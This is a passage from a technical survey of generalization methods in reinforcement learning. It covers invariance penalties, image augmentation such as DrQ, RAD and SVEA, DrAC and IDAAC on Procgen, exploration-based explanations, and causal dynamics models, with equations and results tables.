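Requiring an invariant prediction is also an incomplete answer, because the requirement is hard to enforce. The practical form of invariant risk minimization uses a penalty that only checks whether rescaling the predictor would reduce its error. Kamath and colleagues give an example in which shape predicts the label correctly 90% of the time, while colour does so 80% and 75% of the time in the two training environments but 10% of the time at test. The squared loss at test is 0.18 for the exact method, 0.28 for ordinary training and 0.38 for the practical form.

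### Later tests and successors

*Active Reinforcement Learning over MDPs* (2021), by other researchers, compared several techniques added to PPO, training each on 400 generated instances for 8 million frames. IPO averaged 0.6524, dropout 0.6171 and a penalty on large weights 0.6141. This supports IPO over two standard forms of regularization but does not show how much it improves on plain PPO.

Kirk and colleagues describe a related 2020 method by Bertrán and colleagues that trains separate policies on subsets of the training levels and combines them. It outperformed standard regularization on CoinRun. IPO also combines several policies, so this result fits the possibility that averaging accounts for part of IPO's gains.

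The work with the strongest theory has moved towards conditions on reward and has so far dealt mainly with one-step decisions. In *Invariant Policy Learning* (2021), Saengkyongam and colleagues require the whole distribution of reward, given the chosen variables, to be the same in every environment. They tested this on the records of 5,700 patients taking warfarin, a blood thinner whose correct dose varies from person to person. The environments were four groups of research centres, divided roughly by continent. On the original data, the invariant policy did about as well as policies that ignored the environments. They then hid two genetic factors and added a substitute variable whose link to those factors varied between groups. The invariant policy did better in most of the test groups. In one group it still used the substitute, possibly because the other three groups differed too little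 to reveal that the link was unstable.

The 2023 paper used data from a trial of a phone app. Up to five times a day, at times the user had chosen, the app decided at random whether to suggest a walk. Each of 27 users counted as an environment, and the reward was based on steps in the next half hour. No set of the four candidate variables passed the test for an invariant reward distribution, but five sets passed the test for an invariant effect. Every set that included how often a person used the app failed clearly. Passing is weaker evidence than failing, since a test on limited data can miss real differences. Two of the five sets also passed only narrowly (p-values of 0.08 and 0.09 against a threshold of 0.05). In a simulation based on the trial, a policy that used the effect-invariant sets generalized better to new users than one that used all four variables.

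## Does image augmentation teach an agent to ignore appearance?

Methods that look for invariances by comparing environments can fail when the environments differ too little. A designer who already knows that some change to the image is irrelevant can use image augmentation instead, which needs only one environment. It alters the agent's training images, for example by shifting them or changing their colours, and leaves the recorded actions and rewards unchanged. The designer has to be right that each alteration is irrelevant to the task.

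### Stating an invariance by hand

Kostrikov, Yarats and Fergus (2020), in *Image Augmentation Is All You Need*, make the assumption precise. Let $f$ be an alteration with random settings $\nu$, such as the direction and size of a shift. It is optimality-invariant if

$$Q(s,a)=Q(f(s,\nu),a)$$

for every state, action and setting. Each action then has the same value in the altered image as in the original, so the best action is the same too. Hansen, Su and Wang (2021), in *Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning with ConvNets and Vision Transformers under Data Augmentation*, describe this as creating a bisimulation relation between an image and its altered copy. Deep Bisimulation for Control tries to learn which observations are equivalent, whereas here the designer declares it.

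Whether an altered image can be treated as equivalent to the original depends on the task. A mirrored photograph of a cat still shows a cat, but mirroring an image of CartPole reverses the direction in which the agent should push. Kostrikov and colleagues warn that many alterations that are harmless in image recognition would change the reward in a control task.

In the two-door example, a designer who was suspicious of the light could redraw it at random in every training image. The light would then be right only half the time, so the agent would learn to follow the coin view, which is right 80% of the time. Shifting or recolouring the whole image would not have this effect, because the light would still mark the same door. Likewise, a recoloured CoinRun level still has its coin at the far end.

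### Random shifts and averaged values

Kostrikov and colleagues' method, DrQ, relies mainly on small random shifts. Each time it draws an 84 × 84 image from the store of past experience, it adds 4 pixels to each side by repeating the border pixels. It then crops the result to a random 84 × 84 window, one of 81 possible.

DrQ also averages values over altered copies in two places. The critic learns by moving its estimate for the current image towards a target, which consists of the reward plus the estimated value of the next image. DrQ averages that estimate over $K$ altered copies of the next image:

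$$y_i=r_i+\gamma\,\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K Q\big(f(s_i',\nu'_{i,k}),a'_{i,k}\big).$$

It then fits the values of $M$ altered copies of the current image to this one target, by minimizing

$$\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^M\Big(Q\big(f(s_i,\nu_{i,m}),a_i\big)-y_i\Big)^2.$$

The first average makes the target less noisy. The second pushes the copies towards the same value, as the declared invariance requires. In the control experiments, $K$ and $M$ were both 2.

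The motivation for augmentation was to reduce overfitting. On three control tasks, ordinary SAC performed worse as its encoder grew from 220,000 to 2.4 million parameters. With random shifts, encoders of all sizes performed about equally well. On 26 Atari games, with only 100,000 steps of training, shifts and small brightness changes raised the median score from 5.8% to 26.8%, where 0% is random play and 100% is human play. All these tests used the same tasks and appearance as training, so they measure how fast the agent learns.

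### Faster learning without new appearances

*Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Data* (Laskin, Lee and colleagues, 2020) introduced RAD, which leaves the learning algorithm unchanged and alters the images it receives. The researchers tried ten alterations, including cropping, rotation, black patches and colour changes. They applied the same alteration to all the frames in a stack, since shifting each frame differently would look like motion. The table gives average returns over their six main Control Suite tasks, where the maximum is 1,000.

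| Agent | After 100,000 steps | After 500,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| SAC with unaltered images | 152 | 218 |
| RAD | 717 | 898 |
| SAC with positions and velocities instead of images | 774 | 902 |

By 500,000 steps, RAD performed almost as well as an agent that did not need to interpret images. The largest gain was in walking, from a score of 42 to 918.

These gains probably have little to do with ignoring appearance. Laskin and colleagues tested the two effects of cropping separately and found that moving the image accounted for the benefit, while hiding its edges had little effect. In some tasks, a margin of two extra pixels was enough. Such a small movement can keep a network from fitting the exact pixels of a limited set of images, but it can hardly prepare an agent for a new background.

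Augmentation may help even when the invariance it assumes is false. Laskin and colleagues also multiplied positions and velocities by a random factor, although a pole that leans further generally needs a different push. SAC's mean return rose in all six tasks they tried, but two of the gains were tiny and results often varied widely across the four runs per task.

*Mastering Visual Continuous Control* (Yarats, Fergus and colleagues, 2021) introduced DrQ-v2, an improved version of DrQ. It was the first method without a learned dynamics model to make a simulated humanoid walk using only images. Training took about 86 hours on one graphics processor, compared with about 340 hours for DreamerV2, which does learn a model. The only change to the augmentation was to smooth the shifted images slightly. Other changes included a different actor-critic algorithm, targets that add up three steps of reward,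 a store of experience ten times as large, and exploration noise that declines during training. A faster implementation also processed 96 frames per second instead of 28. Yarats and colleagues tested DrQ-v2 only with the training appearance, so the results don't show whether it can handle new colours or backgrounds.

### The best alteration depends on the test

Laskin and colleagues measured generalization separately, on unseen levels of three Procgen games. These are mean returns after training on 200 levels, with three runs for each entry:

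| Game | PPO | Crop | Coloured patches | Colour jitter | Random convolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigFish | 4.3 | 6.7 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| StarPilot | 20.3 | 24.3 | 24.5 | 20.6 | 11.0 |
| Jumper | 6.0 | 5.2 | 5.6 | 5.9 | 5.2 |

Colour jitter adds noise to the image's colours. Random convolution passes the image through a network layer with random weights, which changes colours and textures but largely preserves shapes. In BigFish, cropping raised the score by more than half, while colour jitter cut it by about two thirds. None of the augmentations improved on PPO in Jumper, where new levels have new layouts.

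The ranking of augmentations changed when the test levels used new artwork. Laskin and colleagues trained agents on 500 CoinRun levels with half of the visual themes and tested them on 1,000 levels with the other half. Colour jitter, random convolution and coloured patches helped more than cropping. Procgen's ordinary test levels use the same artwork as the training levels, so ignoring colour helps less there and may discard useful information.

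*Efficient Scheduling of Data Augmentation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) compares RAD with colour jitter to PPO on three Procgen games. On average, RAD scored 1.04 times as much as PPO in training and 1.16 times as much on unseen backgrounds, so most of the benefit did not show in the training score.

Designers often choose alterations by trial and error. *Sliding Puzzles Gym* (2024) used greyscale conversion and shuffled colour channels for a sliding-tile puzzle because they had worked best in preliminary experiments. For real cameras, designers need more specific knowledge of the sensor. *Now You See That* (2026), on humanoid robots that walk using camera images, explains that alterations to depth images must imitate the sensor's faults, such as lens distortion and noise that varies with distance.

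### How strong alterations destabilize value learning

Strong image alterations can prevent an agent from learning even its training task. Hansen and colleagues trace this to the critic's targets. If the algorithm randomly alters the next image, the target changes with the alteration, although the reward and next state are the same. The critic learns from these noisy targets and uses its own estimates to compute further targets, so errors can spread from one state to another.

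Suppose random recolouring makes the estimated value of the next image vary with a standard deviation of 20. With $\gamma=0.99$, this gives the target a standard deviation of 19.8. Averaging over two independently recoloured copies, as DrQ does, reduces it to 14.0. Computing the target from the unaltered image removes this variation.

Hansen and colleagues' method, SVEA, takes the last approach. It computes one target from the unaltered next image and fits two values to it, one for the current image and one for an altered copy:

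$$L=\alpha\big(Q(s_t,a_t)-y_t\big)^2+\beta\big(Q(f(s_t,\nu),a_t)-y_t\big)^2,\qquad y_t=r_t+\gamma\max_{a'}Q_{\text{target}}(s_{t+1},a').$$

Usually $\alpha=\beta=0.5$. Altered images can also dominate the updates and spoil the value estimates even for ordinary images, and the unaltered half of the loss addresses this problem. The actor trains only on unaltered images but can still benefit from the augmentation because it shares the critic's encoder. In these experiments, "unaltered" images still had DrQ's small random shifts, so SVEA keeps only the stronger alterations out of the target.

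Across five tasks and six alterations, SVEA learned faster than DrQ in 27 of the 30 combinations. The generalization tests used the same five tasks, with training in a single fixed scene. The averages below were among the best of their time:

| Method | Random colours | Video backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| RAD (crop) | 568 | 521 |
| DrQ (shift) | 603 | 578 |
| SODA (random convolution) | 850 | 583 |
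| SODA (overlay) | 826 | 810 |
| SVEA (random convolution) | 895 | 687 |
| SVEA (overlay) | 889 | 848 |

SODA also uses strong alterations, but only in a separate prediction task that trains the encoder. This makes SODA a fairer comparison for SVEA than RAD or DrQ. SVEA's advantage over SODA is much smaller than over those two, except with random convolution on video backgrounds.

The choice of alteration mattered as much as the choice of method. Overlay blends an unrelated picture into the training image, much as the video test puts unrelated pictures behind the robot. SVEA scored 161 points higher on the video test with overlay than with random convolution, but almost the same on the random-colours test. This fits the explanation of Hansen and colleagues, who predict better generalization when the range of alterations is wide enough to include the changes at test.

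An agent may not become fully invariant even to the augmentations it trained with. Hansen and colleagues compared the values that fully trained DrQ agents gave to images before and after alteration. The small shifts used throughout training still changed the values a little, while random convolution and overlay, which the agents had not trained with, changed them considerably.

### When colour marks the goal

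Hansen and colleagues also trained a simulated robot arm whose goal was a red mark, so changing colours could conceivably hide the goal. The table shows success rates in the training scene and in 25 test scenes with different colours, lighting, backgrounds and camera positions.

| Method | Reach: training | Reach: test | Push: training | Push: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DrQ | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.26 |
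| DrQ with random convolution | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| SVEA with random convolution | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.48 |

Adding random convolution to DrQ ruined its performance at pushing a cube to the mark. Hansen and colleagues attribute this to unstable learning, and the reaching results support that explanation. An agent trained only on recoloured images still reached the mark in 77% of the test episodes, so the mark's position must have been visible in those images. With a single mark in the scene, its shape or contrast may be enough to identify it.

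Recolouring can remove all the information in an image about which mark earns the reward. Suppose a robot earns 1 for reaching a red mark and 0 for reaching a green one. The red mark is equally likely to be on either side, and the augmentation swaps the two colours half the time. If the critic learns only from augmented images, its best estimate is 0.5 for each side, so the robot has to guess.

SVEA would only partly avoid this. Among the copies that show red on the left, three quarters come from scenes where red really was on the left. The critic therefore gives the left side a value of 0.75 and the right side 0.25. The robot makes the right choice in the training scene, but its values are wrong by 0.25 because SVEA stabilizes the targets while still training the critic on a false invariance.

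### Noise in the features instead of the pixels

Zelezetsky and colleagues proposed adding noise to the encoder's output, which avoids having to choose how to alter the image. They first trained an encoder in scenes with a fixed appearance, then used principal component analysis to find the directions in which its encodings varied most. Changing the background moved the encodings mostly along these same directions, and the top ten accounted for 87.5% of the movement of the average encoding. The share was 96.1% for distracting figures and 85.2% for changes in the agent's own appearance.

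Only the game state varied in the training images, so these directions also carry information about the task. A new background can therefore produce an encoding that resembles an extreme game state. The method, latent space perturbation, accustoms the policy to such encodings by training it on

$$\hat z=z+\sum_{i=1}^q p_i\sqrt{\lambda_i}\,\varepsilon_i v_i,$$

where $z$ is the encoding, $v_i$ is one of the $q$ main directions, $\lambda_i$ is the variance along it, and $\varepsilon_i$ is standard normal noise. The number $p_i$ sets the strength. If encodings have a standard deviation of 2 along some direction, then $p_i=0.9$ adds noise with a standard deviation of 1.8. The algorithm recomputes the directions regularly as the encoder changes.

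In the researchers' own running and jumping game, perturbing four directions raised the peak average return by up to 20%. Adding equal noise in every direction made the agent perform worse than adding no noise. In RL-ViGen's door-opening robot task, the average reward was about 20 with the method and 13 without it. On Procgen, where the method perturbed only one direction, it beat RAD in four of five games. Training was about 9% slower and used 11.5% more graphics memory.

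Zelezetsky and colleagues tuned the strength and timing of the noise separately for each Procgen game, which may inflate those results. The advantage over ordinary SAC also shrank when they inverted all the colours or changed the background, the distracting figures and the agent all at once. These changes moved the encodings in directions along which they had varied little in training.

The method does not make the encoder ignore appearance, and it cannot protect the features that matter. If the main direction encodes both the intended goal and a spurious cue, the noise blurs both. Perturbing the main direction changed the policy's action probabilities far more in Heist (0.062) than in the other four games (0.005 to 0.017), and Heist was one of the two games that needed weaker noise. Across the five games, greater sensitivity tended to go with weaker noise (correlation −0.68), though five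 games are too few to establish a pattern.

### Invariance from pretrained encoders

Invariance can also come from a model pretrained on a large collection of images. The agent can use a pretrained encoder's features directly, or use a pretrained segmentation model to separate objects from their background. The designer then relies on whatever invariances the earlier training produced. That training often uses augmentation too, teaching the encoder to give similar outputs for altered copies of the same image.

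In *Task-Relevant Representation Decoupling for Visual Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out that a policy can still overfit to an object's colour, texture and lighting after the background is removed, because the object's features can include them.

Wang and colleagues' method, T2RD, trains an encoder from scratch and splits its output into content and style. It alters each image with either random convolution or overlay, because how an agent trained with a single alteration generalizes depends heavily on which one the designer chose. The content part must stay the same after the alteration and, combined with the style part of the original image, must be enough to reconstruct the original encoding. These requirements cannot remove the agent's shadow from the content part, because the shadow is present in every altered copy, so they also require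 the content part and the action to predict the next content part. That requirement seems unlikely to remove the shadow either, because the shadow moves as predictably as the agent.

Zelezetsky and colleagues measured how a frozen DINOv2, a general-purpose pretrained vision transformer, responds to new backgrounds in the Distracting Control Suite. With mild distractions, its encodings varied mostly along the same ten main directions as without distractions. With strong video distractions, more of the variation was in other directions, and this shift was larger than in a small network trained on the task. General pretraining therefore did not make the encoder ignore backgrounds. The experiment compared encodings rather than returns, so a policy trained on DINOv2 might still learn to disregard some of this variation.

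*Semantics-to-Contact* (2026), which presents a method for real robots, notes that most of the evidence on visual generalization also comes from simulators. Researchers can change the colours in a simulator without changing anything else, but a change of lighting in a real room can also add glare or hide an edge that the robot needs to see, so the best action may change.

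## Do invariance penalties help across procedurally generated levels?

Procedurally generated levels provide variation that a designer would otherwise have to add by altering images. An agent trained on 200 Procgen levels formally has 200 training environments. Most of the invariance methods described so far compared ten environments or fewer, so one might expect them to do better on Procgen.

### Two hundred very small environments

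A level is a much smaller environment than a kitchen or a robot with its own friction. In the easy setting of Procgen, built by Cobbe and colleagues, an agent spends about 125,000 steps on each of its 200 training levels, all in one layout. The games are also deterministic, so a sequence of moves that finishes a level once will always finish it. An agent can therefore score well in training by recognizing each level and replaying its sequence.

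An invariance constraint does not rule this out. If the encoding reveals the level, a single predictor can contain a separate rule for each level and be optimal in all of them, as invariant risk minimization requires. The constraint had an effect in the two-door example because the same observations occurred in A and B with different expected rewards. Two levels with different artwork may never produce the same image, in which case there is no shared observation for which to compare expected rewards.

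A designer could instead penalize features that reveal the level. Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the generalization gap is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2D^2}{|L|}\,I(Z_A;L)},$$

where $|L|$ is the number of training levels, $D/2$ is the largest possible size of a return, and $I(Z_A;L)$ measures how much the actor's features reveal about the level. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 10, so $D=20$. Features that fully identify each of 200 levels carry $\ln 200\approx5.3$ units of information, and the bound is 4.6. With 10,000 levels it falls to 0.86, even if the features still identify every level.

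However, removing all information about the level can also remove information the agent needs. In an example from Garcin and colleagues, an agent on an assembly line accepts good parts and rejects defective ones. The ideal encoding has two values, one for each action. If 10% of the parts are defective in one level and 50% in another, those values still contain some information about the level (0.10 nats out of a possible 0.69). A penalty based on a classifier trained to detect the level would therefore penalize the ideal encoding, as it did with the dirty plates in the two kitchens. For this reason, the main penalties for generated levels do not compare levels directly.

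### DrAC ties each image to an altered copy

*Automatic Data Augmentation for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu, Goldstein and colleagues, 2020) starts from a flaw in the simplest way of using augmentation with PPO. If the algorithm replaces the stored image $s$ with an altered copy $f(s)$, PPO's probability ratio becomes $\pi(a|f(s))/\pi_{\text{old}}(a|s)$, which compares probabilities for two different images. Suppose the policy gives an action a probability of 0.9 on the original and 0.3 on the altered copy. The ratio is then 0.33 before any learning, when it should be 1. If the action was bad, PPO's clipping removes the gradient, so the agent learns nothing from the mistake.

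Their method, data-regularized actor-critic (DrAC), keeps the original images in PPO's objective and uses the altered copies only in two penalties:

$$G_\pi=\mathrm{KL}\big[\pi(a|s)\,\|\,\pi(a|f(s,\nu))\big],\qquad G_V=\big(V(s)-V(f(s,\nu))\big)^2.$$

The KL divergence is zero when the policy gives every action the same probability on both images. The full objective is $J_{\text{PPO}}-\alpha_r(G_\pi+G_V)$. Each round of training has four steps:

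1. Collect experience with the current policy.
2. Draw a batch and alter each image with random settings $\nu$.
3. Compute the policy and value on the original images, as targets for the altered ones.
4. Update the actor and critic to increase the full objective.

The designer still has to choose the alteration. A variant called UCB-DrAC chooses among eight of them during training, by maximizing

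$$Q_t(f)+c\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N_t(f)}},$$

where $Q_t(f)$ is the average recent return after updates with alteration $f$, and $N_t(f)$ counts how often the algorithm has used it. The second term favours alterations that it has rarely tried. In the game Ninja the algorithm settled on colour jitter, and in Dodgeball on cropping.

Raileanu and colleagues also checked whether the agents had become invariant. They replaced the background of training images with one from another game and measured how much the action probabilities changed. The average divergence was 0.25 for PPO, 0.19 for augmentation without the penalties (RAD) and 0.16 for UCB-DrAC. The penalties reduced the policy's dependence on the background, but much of it remained.

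### Two levels that look alike and differ in length

A policy may depend on the background because the critic uses it to predict value. *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu and Fergus, 2021) compares two Ninja levels that begin with the same arrangement of platforms and bombs. A PPO agent finishes the level with a black background in 24 steps and the one with a blue background in 50. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 10, so with the paper's discount factor of 0.999, the start is worth $10\times0.999^{24}\approx9.76$ in the short level and 9.51 in the long one. The best first action in both levels is still to move right.

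The critic has to tell the levels apart to predict both values correctly, and at the start the background distinguishes them. Agents that learn from images usually use one encoder for both the actor and the critic, so the actor receives these level-specific features too. The actor may then rely on them, even though an unseen level with a black background isn't necessarily short.

The advantage avoids most of this problem because it depends almost entirely on the action rather than the level. Under a policy that heads straight for the goal, wasting a step lowers the discounted return by 0.1%. The advantage of waiting is therefore about −0.0098 in the short level and −0.0095 in the long one, while the advantage of moving right is 0 in both.

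Raileanu and Fergus accordingly use two networks. The value network predicts returns. The policy network outputs action probabilities and also predicts advantages, which gives its encoder a denser training signal than the policy objective alone. They call this decoupled advantage actor-critic (DAAC). The policy network maximizes

$$J_{\text{DAAC}}=J_\pi+\alpha_sS_\pi-\alpha_a\,\mathbb E\big[(A_\theta(s,a)-\hat A)^2\big],$$

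where $J_\pi$ is PPO's clipped objective, $S_\pi$ rewards varied actions, and $\hat A$ is the advantage computed from the value network's estimates. After each round of experience, the algorithm makes one pass over the data to update the policy network and nine to update the value network.

The invariant version, IDAAC, adds a discriminator $D$. It receives the features of two observations from the same episode and learns to guess which came first. The policy's encoder $E$ trains against it by minimizing

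$$L_E=-\tfrac12\log D\big(E(s_i),E(s_j)\big)-\tfrac12\log\Big(1-D\big(E(s_i),E(s_j)\big)\Big),$$

which is smallest when the discriminator gives each order a probability of one half. The complete objective is $J_{\text{DAAC}}-\alpha_iL_E$. The reasoning is that features which reveal how much of the level remains must contain details of that particular level.

This penalty compares moments within a level, so it removes information about progress, whether or not the agent needs it. Raileanu and Fergus expect it to help mainly in partly visible levels that have a goal and vary in length. It could hurt performance in Heist, where the agent collects keys to open locks, because holding a key reveals that the agent is late in the level. On Heist's training levels, PPO scored 7.1, DAAC 5.2 and IDAAC 4.5. Separating the networks accounts for most of that drop, but the discriminator may have added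 to it.

### Does separating the networks remove level-specific features?

Raileanu and Fergus support their argument with PPO agents trained on 200 to 10,000 levels. Agents trained on more levels scored higher on unseen levels and predicted values less accurately. The correlation fits their account, but adding levels could produce both changes without one causing the other.

Garcin and colleagues found that when PPO's actor and critic had separate encoders, the actor's features held 20% less information about the level than shared features did, and the critic's held 35% more. Separate networks also outperformed a shared network with four times as many parameters, so extra capacity does not explain the benefit of separating them.

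The two papers disagree about advantage prediction. Raileanu and Fergus added it because earlier experiments had shown that a policy network barely learns without the critic's gradients. Garcin and colleagues found that simply separating the policy and value networks improved PPO in both training and testing, and that adding advantage prediction made no noticeable difference. In an ablation by Raileanu and Fergus, a separate policy network that predicted values did worse than one that predicted advantages. Both results would make sense if predicting values hurts the policy network and predicting advantages has little effect.

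Garcin and colleagues also found that data augmentation improved training and test scores for all three algorithms they studied. MICo, a method related to bisimulation metrics, generally lowered scores and in most cases increased the information that features held about the level. Garcin and colleagues suggest that features should hold information that carries over between levels, and that it matters less whether this information is about values, dynamics or something else.

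### Comparing behaviour, mixing images and limiting information

Policy similarity embeddings do compare levels. Agarwal, Machado and colleagues introduced them in *Contrastive Behavioral Similarity Embeddings for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They replace the difference in reward in a bisimulation metric with the difference between the best actions:

$$d(x,y)=\mathrm{dist}\big(\pi^*(x),\pi^*(y)\big)+\gamma\,W_1\big(P^{\pi^*}(\cdot|x),P^{\pi^*}(\cdot|y);d\big).$$

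Two observations are close if the agent should act similarly in both, now and later. A contrastive loss then gives close observations similar encodings. The two Ninja starts would be fairly close, but not identical, because the levels call for different actions later on. The method can compare training levels only once it has good policies for them. Its experiments used a jumping game and control tasks with visual distractions, so they do not show how well it would work on Procgen.

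Mixreg, from *Improving Generalization in Reinforcement Learning with Mixture Regularization* (2020), trains the agent on blends of two observations, $\lambda s_i+(1-\lambda)s_j$, and blends their training targets in the same proportion. If the two observations have values of 8 and 4 and $\lambda=0.75$, the blend's target is 7. Training on these blends encourages the agent's outputs to change smoothly between observations, possibly from different levels, which makes it harder to memorize each observation.

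An information bottleneck penalizes the encoder for the information it keeps about the observation. The penalty is $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}[p(z|s)\,\|\,r(z)]$, where $p(z|s)$ is a noisy encoding of the observation and $r(z)$ is a fixed distribution that does not depend on the observation. IBAC-SNI, which Igl, Ciosek and colleagues proposed in 2019, omits this noise when the agent collects experience and includes it in only part of each update. A bottleneck favours details that predict well in training, whether or not they still predict well in new levels. In the two-door example, a bottleneck that could keep only one clue would keep the light.

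### What the penalties add on Procgen

Raileanu and her co-authors compared most of these methods in the two papers on all 16 games, with 200 training levels, 25 million steps and 10 runs. The table gives average scores as a percentage of PPO's, with standard deviations between 3 and 11 points.

| Method | Main change to training | Training levels | Unseen levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | None | 100 | 100 |
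| IBAC-SNI | Limits information in the features | 103 | 103 |
| Mixreg | Blends observations | 104 | 115 |
| Prioritized level replay | Selects levels with most left to learn | 107 | 128 |
| RAD, best alteration for each game | Augments images | 109 | 131 |
| DrAC, best alteration for each game | Adds the two penalties | 120 | 138 |
| UCB-DrAC | Also chooses the alteration | 119 | 140 |
| Phasic policy gradient | Updates policy and value in separate phases | 145 | 152 |
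| DAAC | Separates networks, predicts advantages | 131 | 162 |
| IDAAC | Adds the discriminator | 132 | 164 |

The penalties account for little of the improvement. Augmentation alone provides 31 points of DrAC's 38-point gain over PPO. The penalties matter more when the augmentation is a poor choice. RAD fell well below PPO with greyscale or random convolution in Chaser, Miner and StarPilot, while DrAC matched or exceeded PPO.

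IDAAC's discriminator adds 1.4 points to DAAC's 162.3. IDAAC scored higher than DAAC in 12 of the 16 games and lower in three, so the effect may be real, but it is small. The best penalty weight for Procgen was 0.001, the lowest of the six values Raileanu and Fergus tried. Prioritized level replay, which has no invariance penalty, scored 28 points higher than PPO.

Averages relative to PPO also exaggerate the typical gain. IDAAC scored 5.0 times as much as PPO in BigFish and 4.5 times as much in Plunder, where PPO did badly, but only about 1.4 times as much in the median game. None of the methods clearly beats chance in Heist, where Keshari measured 3.15 for random play on unseen levels. IDAAC's score of 3.5 there is still 40% higher than PPO's 2.5.

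Keshari's other Heist results show why a smaller gap between training and test scores can mislead. After 25 million steps, PPO agents scored 6.94 on training levels, far above chance, but 3.00 on unseen ones. Changing the encoder reduced the gap by a statistically significant 1.06, but test scores were near chance with both encoders. Keshari also examined the evaluation code of twelve Procgen projects and found that six, including RAD, mixreg and IBAC-SNI, reported test scores as running averages during training. These averages combine scores from several versions of the policy, so scores from different papers are only roughly comparable.

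### More levels and larger networks

Adding training levels helps in a way that no penalty in the table has matched. Cobbe and colleagues found that it eventually closed the gap between training and test scores and, beyond a certain number of levels, often raised the training score as well. They suggest that easier levels prepare the agent for harder ones. Where a generator can supply more levels without extra work, adding them is simpler than designing a penalty.

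Larger networks help too. When Cobbe and colleagues doubled and quadrupled the number of channels in their network, which multiplies the parameters by about 4 and 16, the larger networks learned faster and performed better on unseen levels. A small network that was standard for Atari games almost completely failed to learn.

Jesson and Jiang (2024), in *Improving Generalization on the ProcGen Benchmark with Simple Architectural Changes and Scale*, started with VSOP, an actor-critic algorithm that uses dropout to vary its exploration. They gave it the last 16 frames instead of one, applied convolutions over time as well as space, and doubled the channels. With 200 training levels and five runs, its mean normalized test score rose from 0.42 to 0.64. On the same scale, Raileanu and Fergus's reported scores average about 0.31 for PPO and 0.50 for IDAAC. The larger VSOP agent scored higher than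 both without an invariance penalty, though Jesson and Jiang did not separate the effects of adding frames and adding channels.

### Is poor exploration the real cause?

PPO gained nothing overall from eight frames and the new convolutions, and in some games it got worse. Jesson and Jiang suspect that it doesn't collect enough informative experience to benefit from a better network. This agrees with a rival explanation of the generalization gap, which Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu (2023) illustrate with a 5 × 5 grid in *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*. During training, the agent always starts in one corner and must reach an adjacent corner. At test time, it starts in a third corner. It stores a separate value for every square and action, so it has no encoder that could learn a spurious feature.

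Jiang and colleagues trained one agent that occasionally acted at random and another that favoured actions it had rarely tried. Over 100 runs, both learned the best route from the training start. When tested from a new start, the first often did badly, while the second reliably found the best route. The first agent had too little experience of the squares on the new route, and an invariance penalty could not have provided that experience.

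For Procgen, they developed Exploration via Distributional Ensemble (EDE). Its network has $M$ output heads, each of which predicts $N$ quantiles of the return. If $\theta_{ij}$ is head $i$'s estimate of quantile $j$ and $\bar\theta_j$ is the average over heads, the agent's uncertainty from lack of experience is

$$\hat\sigma^2_{\text{epi}}(s,a)=\frac1{NM}\sum_{j=1}^N\sum_{i=1}^M\big(\theta_{ij}(s,a)-\bar\theta_j(s,a)\big)^2.$$

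During training, the agent picks the action with the highest $Q(s,a)+\varphi\,\hat\sigma_{\text{epi}}(s,a)$, where the second term is a bonus based on how much the heads disagree. If the agent cannot tell which of the two Ninja levels it is in, the return from the start remains uncertain however often it plays. With enough experience, all the heads predict the same spread of returns, so the bonus disappears. An agent that explored wherever returns were uncertain would keep going back to the start. Methods that explore this way did worse than ordinary DQN on Procgen.

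With 200 training levels and five runs, EDE had a higher median than IDAAC and a higher average over the middle half of the scores, while their plain means were about equal. EDE uses no invariance penalty, and Jiang and colleagues tuned it on only one game, but it needs more compute because it runs an ensemble. The result shows that better exploration can bring gains as large as IDAAC's, but EDE differs from PPO in too many other ways to conclude that poor exploration causes most of PPO's gap.

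Exploration and representation may also be hard to separate. Weltevrede and colleagues attribute the benefit of longer exploration in their four-room grid to better features, but Jiang and colleagues' grid example has no features to improve.

Research from 2026 points to other causes as well. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* reports higher test scores than PPO in most Procgen games from steadier value estimates alone. The advantage was smaller in games where exploration is the main difficulty, which is consistent with both problems contributing. Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments*, trace some of PPO's plateaus to noisy estimates of its objective rather than poor exploration. By running more than a million environments in parallel,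 they kept performance rising for up to a trillion steps in a complex open-ended task. Their result concerns progress in training, but an agent that has stalled on its training levels will seldom do well on new ones.

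## Do causal models of the dynamics help in unseen situations?

An agent can make better use of limited experience by learning a model of the dynamics, which predicts how actions change the state. It can then plan with the model or train on simulated experience. But a model learned in a narrow range of situations may itself rely on spurious features. Causal models of the dynamics are meant to prevent this by predicting each variable only from its direct causes, called its parents.

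### Separate causes for each variable

Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Dynamics Learning for Task-Independent State Abstraction*, describe a room with a clock and two doors that a robot can open. A dense model predicts the next angle of door A from everything in the room, including door B and the clock. Its prediction may be wrong when the clock shows a time that never occurred in training. A causal model has a separate predictor for each variable:

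$$P(s'|s,a)=\prod_i p\big(s'^{\,i}\,\big|\,\mathrm{PA}_i\big),$$

where $\mathrm{PA}_i$ are the parents of variable $i$ among the current variables and the action. The parents of door A are its own angle and the action, so a new time on the clock cannot affect the prediction.

If each of the two doors has 10 possible angles and the clock shows 12 times, the room has 1,200 states. The predictor for door A needs experience of each action at only 10 angles to work in all 1,200 states. This doesn't help when door A is at an unfamiliar angle. Keeping only the ancestors of the reward, as Zhang and colleagues did for block MDPs, can remove the clock. But if the task involves both doors, a dense model of the remaining variables may still make its predictions for one door depend on the other.

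Tomar, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Model-Invariant State Abstractions for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, express the same idea as a separate abstraction $\phi_i$ for each variable. It merges two states exactly when they give the same probabilities for that variable's next value under every action:

$$\phi_i(x_1)=\phi_i(x_2)\iff P(x'^{\,i}|x_1,a)=P(x'^{\,i}|x_2,a)\ \text{ for all } a.$$

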